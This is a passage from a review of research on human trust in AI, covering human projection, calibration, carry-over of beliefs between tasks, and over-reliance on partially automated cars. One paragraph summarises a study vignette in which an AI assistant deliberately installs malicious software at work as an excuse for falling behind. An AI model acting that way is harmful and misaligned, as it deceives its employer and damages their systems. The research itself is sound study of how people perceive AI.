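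The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and depend almost entirely on the questions each model got wrong, because at this threshold a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

The score doesn't measure people's decisions about when to use a model, either. A user who needs to be 99% sure of a right answer won't give GPT-4 a question if she thinks it has a 60% chance of getting it right. But if GPT-4 would have got that question wrong, her 60% estimate still lowers its score. The results suggest that people would be slightly more confident about GPT-4's wrong answers than about other models', but not that anyone would lose more by using GPT-4.

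Two examples give more direct evidence that people can generalise wrongly from a correct answer. In the first, the larger Llama-2 model correctly worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a similar problem with nearly identical wording, but it failed. In the second, the model calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

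### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge an AI from its answers much as they would judge a student. In what they call the ability model, everyone has a single level of ability within a subject, and every task has a level of difficulty. Failing an easy task is a strong sign of low ability, and passing a hard one of high ability.

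Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. After seeing one answer, a teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should update her view as follows.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A wrong answer to an easy problem | 20% |
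| A wrong answer to a hard problem | 33% |
| A right answer to an easy problem | 54% |
| A right answer to a hard problem | 75% |

This reasoning works for an AI only if the teacher knows which problems are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people instead rely at least partly on what is hard for humans, and call this human projection. In their model, people estimate a task's difficulty for the AI as a weighted average of its difficulty for humans and its true difficulty for the AI, with a weight λ on human difficulty. Suppose 90% of people fail a problem, but for the AI it is only as hard as a problem that 20% of people fail. Someone with a λ of 0.5 will treat it as a problem that 55% of people fail, and someone with a λ of 1 will assume it is as hard for the AI as for people.

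To test this, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was almost unrelated to how hard the problems were for people, and it got about a fifth of them wrong at every level of difficulty.

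In the main experiment, participants each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (911 people) or a randomly chosen person (222 people) had got each one right. Those who judged ChatGPT gave it an 80% chance on average, close to its actual success rate of 82%. But they over-trusted it on easy problems and under-trusted it on hard ones, giving it about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

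Their trust was therefore almost perfectly calibrated overall, but they trusted ChatGPT differently on problems where it was about equally reliable, which is the opposite of the mistake the household robot's owner made.

As problems got harder, participants' expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. Participants may have only partly assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT, or they may have thought of it as a person who is very good at maths. The participants who were most optimistic about other people predicted nearly the same pattern for them as the group asked about ChatGPT predicted for it.

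Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one more hard problem. They revised their estimate after seeing whether it had solved a different problem. As the ability model predicts, they raised their estimate more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, by about 13 points according to the researchers' statistical model. They lowered it more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, but only by about 5 points.

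Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so how hard a task is for people may be their best guide to whether the AI can do it. A user who ignored human difficulty and tracked the AI's results task by task might end up with more accurate beliefs, but would probably learn more slowly and might miss useful help in the meantime.

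### Sixty chances to learn

Dreyfuss and Raux show that experience may not correct these beliefs. Suppose a manager has easy and hard tasks, and people are better than the AI at the easy ones but worse at the hard ones. She should use the AI only for the hard tasks. But if she fully projects human difficulty onto it, she ends up using it for everything or for nothing. For example, when she sees the AI beat people at the hard tasks, she concludes that it has more ability than they do and must beat them at the easy tasks too.

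She can go on indefinitely without using it for anything, because she is in the closed loop that Lee and See describe and never sees evidence that would change her mind. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, also argues that repeated use doesn't fully eliminate misjudgments of what an AI can do.

In an experiment based on this model, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI. Half the problems were easy (people got 78% of them right) and half were hard (people got 23% right). The AI got 66% of each kind right. After each decision, participants saw whether the person or AI they had picked got the problem right. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

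Some participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and seemed to type out its answers in the introduction. Others worked with the same AI presented as a "black box", which the researchers described without reference to a person. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

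The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption is between about 20 people and 9. An earlier sample of 309 people also over-adopted less with the black box, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the second sample that the problems were at "grade school" and "high school" level.

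People also expected less of the black box from the start, which could have made them less likely to use it for everything, but the difference remained about the same after the researchers adjusted for those expectations. Participants' beliefs about the two kinds of problem are stronger evidence for projection. People who expected Morgan to do well on one kind tended to expect it to do well on the other, while for the black box this link had disappeared by the end. Morgan's name, logo and wording all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

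Giving the AI all of the final 20 problems was also a fairly small mistake here. It would get about 13.2 right, compared with 14.4 for the best division of problems between the person and the AI. Someone who never used the AI would get only about 10.1.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also project onto a chatbot their own sense of which questions are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey searches a collection of answers that the site's staff have checked for the closest match to a parent's question. The answers are good, but Dewey sometimes picks the answer to a different question.

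For example, a parent might ask which brand of car seat to buy. If Dewey explained where in the car to install a seat, the answer would be useless, but the misunderstanding would make some sense. If it recommended a brand of baby food, few parents could imagine a person making the same mistake. The researchers collected pairs of real conversations like these. The question was the same in both, and parents rated the answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other.

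In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three conversations in which Dewey gave a useful answer and then two in which it did not. Half saw reasonable misunderstandings and half saw unreasonable ones. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more among the parents who saw unreasonable misunderstandings. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 49% of the parents who had seen reasonable misunderstandings chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

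Within three weeks, only about 15 parents (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second had asked it a question. Because so few did, the choice of link is the more reliable result, although participants gave up nothing by choosing and had only read other people's conversations.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so its reliability cannot explain why they trusted it differently. The second group may have trusted it too little, since Dreyfuss and Raux report that most of Dewey's answers are very useful, which makes its strange mistakes a weaker sign of poor quality than people assumed. Strange mistakes may also do less harm when they are this obvious, because a parent choosing a car seat can see that advice about baby food is irrelevant.

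In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), Raux suggests that developers could train models with more weight on avoiding the mistakes that damage people's trust most. This would help if people trust a good model too little. But if developers replaced a poor model's strange mistakes with as many ordinary ones, people would trust it more even though it was no more reliable.

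### Expecting one general ability

The ability model concerns a single subject, such as maths. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied what people expect across subjects. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI systems and people who did about equally well on each topic, so participants had no good reason to expect different patterns from the two.

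Among participants who never saw the scores, those judging an AI expected it to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, while those judging another person expected a lead of only 0.8. Feedback reduced the AI's imagined advantage, but after many rounds, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than people who had done equally well.

Participants learned that the AI was better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But participants expected the AI's abilities across topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even after seeing scores that showed otherwise. Their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underestimated it on its strong topics and overestimated it on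 its weak ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had limited resolution.

Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, found that most answers don't change what people expect of a model on other questions. The difference may arise because participants in that survey saw a single answer, which is weak evidence, while Kelly and colleagues' participants saw the score for a set of 12 questions. People may also already believe that an AI is good at everything, in which case one more correct answer gives them no reason to raise their estimate. Neither study tested this explanation.

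### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

So far, every question has had a correct answer. But when a user asks an AI to decide how much of her money to invest or give away, the AI succeeds if it chooses what she would have wanted. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people predict what an AI would choose in such cases. In January 2025, 300 participants made nine decisions about tokens worth real money, then predicted what an AI would choose on average if asked to decide for a user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

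| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, with a 50% chance of multiplying them by 2.5 | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

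In all nine decisions, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. For every 10 more tokens out of 100 that a participant gave a stranger, they predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. GPT-4o's average choice did not depend on who was predicting it, so these differences between participants could only make some of their predictions worse.

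Participants might have repeated their own earlier answers, so He and colleagues also asked them to predict how many tokens, up to 200, the AI would give away in a decision that nobody had made in the first part. People who had been generous in the other giving decisions expected the AI to be more generous here too. Their predictions were much less closely related to how much they had bet in the risky decisions.

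People who used AI at least two days a week did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately than other participants, and there was no clear sign that they projected their own tastes onto it any less. The 33 participants who copied text during the experiment made errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them asked a chatbot.

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants projected their own tastes about as much, but their average predictions were much more accurate. For instance, they expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the actual average was 20. Expecting typical human choices works well for predicting people, but it misled participants about GPT-4o.

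He and colleagues also show how this mistake can make an improvement to the AI harmful. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made for her and her ideal choice. If she decides quickly herself, she loses 1 on average, and studying the problem would be too much trouble. She thinks the AI's choices are half as far from her ideal as they really are.

If the AI is off by 2.1, she thinks it is off by 1.05 and expects to lose 1.1 by using it, so she decides for herself and loses 1. Developers then improve the AI so that it is off by only 1.9. She now thinks it is off by 0.95 and expects to lose 0.9, so she lets it decide and actually loses 3.6. As in Vafa and colleagues' calculus example, the better AI leaves her worse off because she now uses it where she shouldn't. Improving the AI until it was off by less than 1 would solve the problem, because it would then choose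 better than she does.

### Findings about people and findings about old models

All the AI systems in these studies are now obsolete, but the results about what people expected still describe the people who took part. Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems that people find hard, expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, and expected an AI to share their tastes. He and colleagues think this last tendency may persist as AI improves, because people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same AI.

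The accuracy of those expectations depended on the model. GPT-3.5 failed about as often on easy maths problems as on hard ones, and GPT-4o was more generous than people. He and colleagues also compared participants' predictions with the choices of three other models. In a few cases, the predictions were closer to the model's choices than to people's, so the same prediction could be wrong about one model and fairly accurate about another.

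Judging how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for people may now work better than it did with GPT-3.5, at least for some tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate a task's difficulty for AI from which models succeed at it. This difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, so it increases by about as much between a six-minute task and a one-hour task as between a one-hour task and a ten-hour task. Someone who expects an AI to fail more often at tasks that take people longer will usually be right.

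That doesn't contradict what Dreyfuss and Raux found. They measured difficulty by how many people got a short maths problem wrong, not by how long a task takes. Even when the overall trend is strong, a model can still fail at particular tasks that people find easy, and a user can't tell from the trend which ones.

People's expectations may also have changed. Vafa and colleagues suggest collecting new data over time because people may generalise differently as they learn more about what language models can do.

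### When easy mistakes did not cost more

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off using an AI. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

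Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own instructions. They earned 50 cents for each diagram the tool got right. The computer drew a random price each time, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under these rules, it made sense for participants to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth.

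More mistakes led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen mistakes on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen them on complex diagrams bid 25, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). The researchers had expected simple mistakes to reduce bids more, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results.

Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways an AI can be predictable. Its pattern of successes may match what people already expect, as when it fails only at hard tasks. Or the pattern may be clear, so that people can learn it even if it surprises them. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment, a pattern of failing at simple tasks was about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing at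 complex ones. If people mainly care about clarity, they had no reason to prefer either version of the tool.

This is plausible, but the average bids fit another explanation equally well. Suppose two people each see three mistakes in ten diagrams, but one person sees them on simple diagrams and the other on complex ones. If both learn the pattern, each should bid less for the kind of diagram where they saw mistakes and more for the other kind, so their average bids might be the same. Their averages would also be the same if they ignored the pattern and just counted mistakes. Researchers would need to compare bids for simple and complex diagrams separately to tell the two explanations apart.

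The bids may also not have been sensitive enough to show a small effect. A bid of 27 cents suggests that the bidder sees about a 54% chance of earning the 50 cents, and a bid of 21 cents suggests 42%. So when the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, the chance implied by the bids fell by only 12 points. Participants may have bid cautiously, or doubted their own ability to write good instructions. The experiment can probably rule out a difference of 5 cents between simple and complex mistakes, but not one of 2 or 3 cents, which is about how much two additional mistakes lowered the bids.

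The result might differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's for several other reasons. Their participants saw a single success or failure before revising their estimate, so its difficulty was one of the few pieces of information they had. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results and a summary of how often the tool had failed. The gap in difficulty was also smaller in Anthis and colleagues' experiment. A diagram with seven boxes is more work than one with three, but most people could draw either, whereas most people failed Dreyfuss and Raux's hardest maths problems. Finally, Dreyfuss and Raux found only a modest effect of difficulty after failures. Their larger effect came after successes, which Anthis and colleagues did not set out to test.

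The two studies also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux asked people how likely ChatGPT was to answer a particular problem correctly. Anthis and colleagues used bids, which also depend on how people feel about risk and effort. Their participants also answered questions before and after the task about how useful they expected AI in general to be. These answers became significantly less favourable after mistakes on simple diagrams than after mistakes on complex ones, but they don't show what people expected from the tool itself.

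Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five mistakes on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that it can fail at easy tasks. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference appeared only among people who saw five mistakes, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

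Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the pattern of mistakes is hard to spot. The tool might fail whenever a label contains an unusual character, or at random. They expect people to bid less for such a tool than they do for one that reliably fails at simple diagrams, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

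## Experiments on trust that carries over during repeated use

Someone who uses an AI every day has many more chances to correct a wrong first impression than a participant who sees one answer or ten diagrams. But many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still gave the AI the wrong problems after 60 rounds, while people in other experiments learned quickly. The results seem to depend partly on how much evidence people get about each task before they move on to the next.

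### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 US adults work with what looked like a single AI assistant. Participants checked the grammar of sentences, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants.

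In each round, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right. They also gave an estimate before the first round of each task.

Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than others' started the next task with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. The researchers conclude that people carry a general impression of the AI from task to task.

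Part of this link may arise because some people expect more of any machine, regardless of what they saw the AI do. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with starting beliefs about 8 points higher. People with high general trust will tend to finish one task with a high belief and start the next with a high belief, even if they learn nothing from either. The researchers found that neither AI literacy nor a liking for mental effort explained the link, but they did not include general trust in automation in this check.

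When they compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points in 10 and was not significant. That comparison probably understates the carry-over, because it uses only two starting beliefs per person. Someone who happens to start her second task with an unusually high belief will probably also finish it with a fairly high one, and her next starting belief will look like a drop.

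The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, because personality can't explain differences that depend on which task came first. For every 10 points of accuracy in the task they had just done, participants started the next one with beliefs 0.9 points higher. Experience with one task does carry over, but people who came from the picture questions started only about 5 points higher than people who came from grammar, although accuracy on the two tasks differed by 60 points.

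Participants also had little idea in advance which tasks the AI would be good at. The AI was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar, but among participants who had finished the previous task with the same belief, starting beliefs were about 2.5 points lower for pictures, a difference that was not significant. Anyone who starts both tasks with the same belief must be at least 30 points wrong about one of them, which is a much larger error than the carry-over.

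### How far each answer should move a belief

The researchers compared participants' beliefs with a standard called the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a starting belief as a record of imaginary past attempts. Suppose a participant thinks the AI will be right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get six out of ten answers right. If its next answer is right, the record becomes seven out of eleven and her belief should rise to 63.6%. If the answer is wrong, the record becomes six out of eleven and her belief should fall to 54.5%.

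In general, the belief should move by (f − m)/(n + t). Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is her belief before the answer, n is the number of imaginary attempts, and t is the number of real answers she has seen, including this one. Someone whose 60% belief was worth only two imaginary attempts should raise it to 73% after one right answer.

To estimate n, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Participants' beliefs then moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as their predictions implied. At that rate, the woman in the example would raise her estimate to about 62% after a right answer and lower it to about 57% after a wrong one.

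People probably update too little, but the exact rate is uncertain. The main analysis used 3,430 updates, fewer than half of those in the experiment, because many of the hypothetical answers didn't fit the model. Looser rules for including data gave similar rates of 47% to 49%. Careless hypothetical answers could also make people look slower to update than they are. Someone who says one answer would move her by 20 points, and then moves by 5, counts as under-reacting even if 5 was sensible.

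Suppose the same woman starts both the picture and grammar tasks at 60%, with ten imaginary attempts behind each belief. If the AI then gets nine of ten picture questions right, a perfect Bayesian would raise her belief to 75%, but someone updating at about half that rate would reach only 68%. If it gets three of ten grammar questions right, the Bayesian belief would fall to 45%, but hers would fall only to 52%. Her trust would then differ by 16 points between tasks on which the AI's accuracy differs by 60 points. Slow updating is only part of the problem. Even a perfect Bayesian with her starting beliefs would be 15 points off on each task, because ten answers are not enough to outweigh those beliefs.

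Participants acted on these beliefs. A 10-point higher belief in the AI raised the odds that a participant would let it answer by about 21%, while 10-point higher self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. At the same level of belief in the AI, the odds of handing over a picture question were about three times the odds for a grammar question, perhaps because people felt better able to check grammar themselves.

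### Whether people should start afresh

The researchers treat any carry-over as an error. They argue that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each new task, because an AI's accuracy can vary between tasks. But an AI's skills at two tasks can differ and still be correlated. As with the mugs and wine glasses, the right amount of carry-over depends on that correlation. If it is 0.3 or 0.4, carrying over 3 or 4 points in every 10 is right.

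In this experiment, good performance on one task was a reason to expect worse on the next, because every participant met each level of accuracy once. Someone who began with pictures (90%) went on to tasks that averaged 45%, and someone who began with grammar (30%) went on to tasks that averaged 75%. Participants had no way to know this, but one who did would have lowered her expectations for the later tasks by 5 points for every extra 10 points of accuracy on the first. There is no reason to think real assistants follow this pattern. To find out whether carry-over misleads people outside the laboratory, researchers would have to measure how real systems' performance on different tasks is related.

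The same problem affects *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of a working AI model in which 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs each wrote one charity advertisement in English and one in Spanish. They had help from a small Llama model that followed instructions better in English. People who started with Spanish then used the assistant less for English. They may have tired of it, although that would not explain why people who started with English seem, if anything, to have used it more for Spanish. The evidence is weak because each group had only 16 people.

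Biswas and colleagues say these writers violated "choice independence", the principle that experience with one task should not affect choices about an unrelated one. But the same model wrote both languages, so clumsy Spanish may be some evidence about its English. Using the assistant less didn't seem to do harm, since readers donated about as much to the charity regardless of the order in which people wrote.

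They also describe two earlier experiments. In one, an AI's systematic error in one prediction task reduced people's trust in it on a second, independent task, even though its predictions there were as good as possible. In the other, people decided how far to trust an AI on unfamiliar items by how well it had done on familiar ones, which seems reasonable because they could check only the familiar ones.

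### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People can learn much more when they stay with one task. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and found out immediately. Every colour actually had the same number of dots, so the animation didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how its confidence related to whether it was right.

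Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI for 50 rounds.

| AI's confidence | When to accept its answer | Correct judgments in first 10 rounds | Correct judgments in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have got 97% right. Participants came fairly close to this in three of the groups, and an AI that exaggerated its confidence misled them only at first.

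Li and Steyvers model this learning with the formula L(v) = b + w × L(c), where c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, and L(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%. In the formula, b is the person's baseline trust and w is how much weight the person gives to the AI's confidence. After each round, b and w both change in proportion to how far the person's expectation was from the result.

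At the start, b was about 0.6, so a typical participant thought the AI had a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, which lowered that estimate to 13%. Participants also learned to give more weight to differences in the AI's confidence, as shown by the rise in w from about 0.5 to nearly 3.

People found the reversed signal much harder to use. In that group, 44% were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers say that these participants resisted giving up their initial view that higher confidence means higher accuracy. But the participants' estimated w had fallen to about zero by the end. They seem to have stopped believing the AI's confidence without noticing that lower confidence meant higher accuracy.

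### Choosing when to silence an AI teammate

Expert quiz players learned under less controlled conditions in two tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*. The 23 players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16, which they at first knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

For some questions, any player could interrupt with an answer, including the AI. A wrong interruption cost the team points and shut all its members out of the question, so teams could mute an AI they didn't trust. Eight of the nine teams earned more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. Those teams captured 79% of the gain they could have made if they had known in advance how every question would go. The teams' trust seems to have had some resolution, since they muted up to 30% more often on topics where the AI systems were weaker, such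 as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history.

Gor and colleagues also report that only 9% of muting decisions came at the best possible moment and 73% came too late. But this compares teams with an ideal player who knows in advance what will happen. A team that waits for an AI to make mistakes before muting it will usually count as late, even if it learns from those mistakes as fast as possible.

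On other questions, a team gave its own answer first, then saw answers from two AI teammates and made a final choice. Teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82% of the time after. When the two AI teammates disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. The AI teammates and question topics changed from round to round, so learning may not explain the whole increase.

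The players did have trouble when an AI made the same mistake they had. If a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The AI's agreement made the wrong answer more convincing, even though agreement is often a good sign that an answer is right.

### Why learning was slower across tasks

Feedback can't explain why people learned more about the dots than about the three-task assistant, because participants in both experiments saw the right answer after every round. Practice probably explains some of the difference, since people had 50 rounds to learn about the dots and only ten for each of the three tasks. Li and Steyvers' participants weren't doing very well after ten rounds either. If they had switched to a different AI at that point, they might have seemed like slow learners too.

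People could also use the confidence figure to decide which of the AI's answers to accept. The three-task assistant gave no such signal, so participants could learn at most how often it was right from its record. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of this. An AI with a 60% chance of getting each answer right will get between four and eight out of ten right about 90% of the time.

The experiments also measured different things. Li and Steyvers scored yes-or-no judgments, which can be correct even if the belief behind them is far from accurate, while the three-task experiment measured the beliefs themselves.

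What people learn can also go out of date. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers made an AI's advice worse partway through a task. People's performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered. In a separate art task, misleading advice on five questions lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. Participants who coped best with these questions tended to do worse on the 19 where the AI was right. So part of the difference between people probably came from how readily they followed the AI in general, rather than how well they could tell good advice from bad.

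People outside the laboratory often get less feedback than these participants did. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether code runs, but a traveller who follows an AI's itinerary may never know whether a better one existed. Li and Steyvers also didn't test whether people who learn that an AI exaggerates its confidence about dots would expect it to exaggerate about anything else. Researchers could train people on one task until their trust was accurate, and measure their starting beliefs about a second. If the AI were overconfident on both tasks for some participants and on only one for others, the results would show when carry-over helps and when it misleads.

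### Distrust of other AI systems

Distrust can also spread from one AI to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost many of her care hours because of a miscalculation. Some read that an algorithm had made the error, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

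Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by showing that people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. In a later experiment, some participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. This reduced the gap from 0.89 to 0.19 points, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Everyone in these two experiments had read about a failure, so part of the original gap might reflect a low opinion of algorithms in general. But if that were the whole explanation, the information about contractors shouldn't have made so much difference. Two states that buy the same software may well get the same errors, so, as with carry-over between tasks, spreading distrust from one system to another is a mistake only if people overestimate how similar the systems are.

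Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied wrongdoing instead of mistakes. Participants read about an assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind or did nothing wrong. When the assistant was an AI, the wrongdoing raised participants' ratings of how likely AI systems in general were to act immorally from 2.51 to 3.61 out of 7. When the assistant was human, ratings of humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15.

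The AI ratings changed more, but people still thought humans were more likely to act immorally. In an earlier experiment, Manoli and colleagues asked about narrower groups, chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. The bad behaviour affected ratings of both groups similarly. All these ratings concern whether an AI would deliberately do harm, so they don't show whether people would also expect other AI systems to make more mistakes.

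## Evidence from cars, consultants and software agents in use

In an experiment, researchers can ask people what they expect of a machine and compare the answers with its record. Data from everyday use mostly show reliance rather than expectations, such as a driver looking at her phone while the car steers or a programmer letting an agent work without approving each step. Some machines also have good reliability data, but these usually come from a different source than the data on reliance and often cover different tasks.

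### Drivers who treat partial automation as self-driving

A partially automated car steers within its lane and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Users of all three systems also said they were more likely to eat, text or do similar things with the system on than when driving unassisted.

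None of these cars could drive itself, so many of these drivers probably over-trusted them. But the survey measured drivers' comfort, not how reliable they thought the car was. One driver may be comfortable because she thinks the car will handle anything, and another because she thinks she can look up in time if it doesn't. The second driver may judge the car correctly but overestimate how quickly she would react.

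Super Cruise and Autopilot lock out drivers who don't pay attention. About 40% of their users said the system had switched off while they were driving and would not come back on, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022). This is better evidence of over-reliance than the answers about comfort, but it doesn't show what the drivers expected.

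The gap between the systems is harder to explain. Autopilot and ProPILOT both required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, yet their users answered very differently, so that rule can't be the whole reason. The systems also respond differently to steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that ProPILOT stays on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Autopilot and Super Cruise stop centring the car. A driver who can steer without switching the system off may still think of driving as her job.

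That fits the figures, but many other differences between the three products could also explain them. People who want a car that drives itself may be more likely to buy a Tesla. The researchers also warn that the three groups of owners differ, so their attitudes may not generalise. Researchers would have to assign drivers to systems at random to separate the effect of the design from the effect of who buys the car.

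People form some of their expectations before they drive. In an earlier IIHS study, researchers asked people about two randomly chosen systems, identified by names such as "Autopilot" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Many overestimated how advanced the systems were, as InsideEVs reported in *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, came to a similar view by studying crashes. It opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added stronger warnings and checks on drivers' attention. When the regulator closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It linked misuse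 of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem.

The investigators studied crashes, so their evidence leaves out drivers who relied on Autopilot just as heavily and arrived safely. It shows that over-reliance can kill people but not how common it is. The investigators also had to infer drivers' expectations largely from what the drivers did, or failed to do, before impact.

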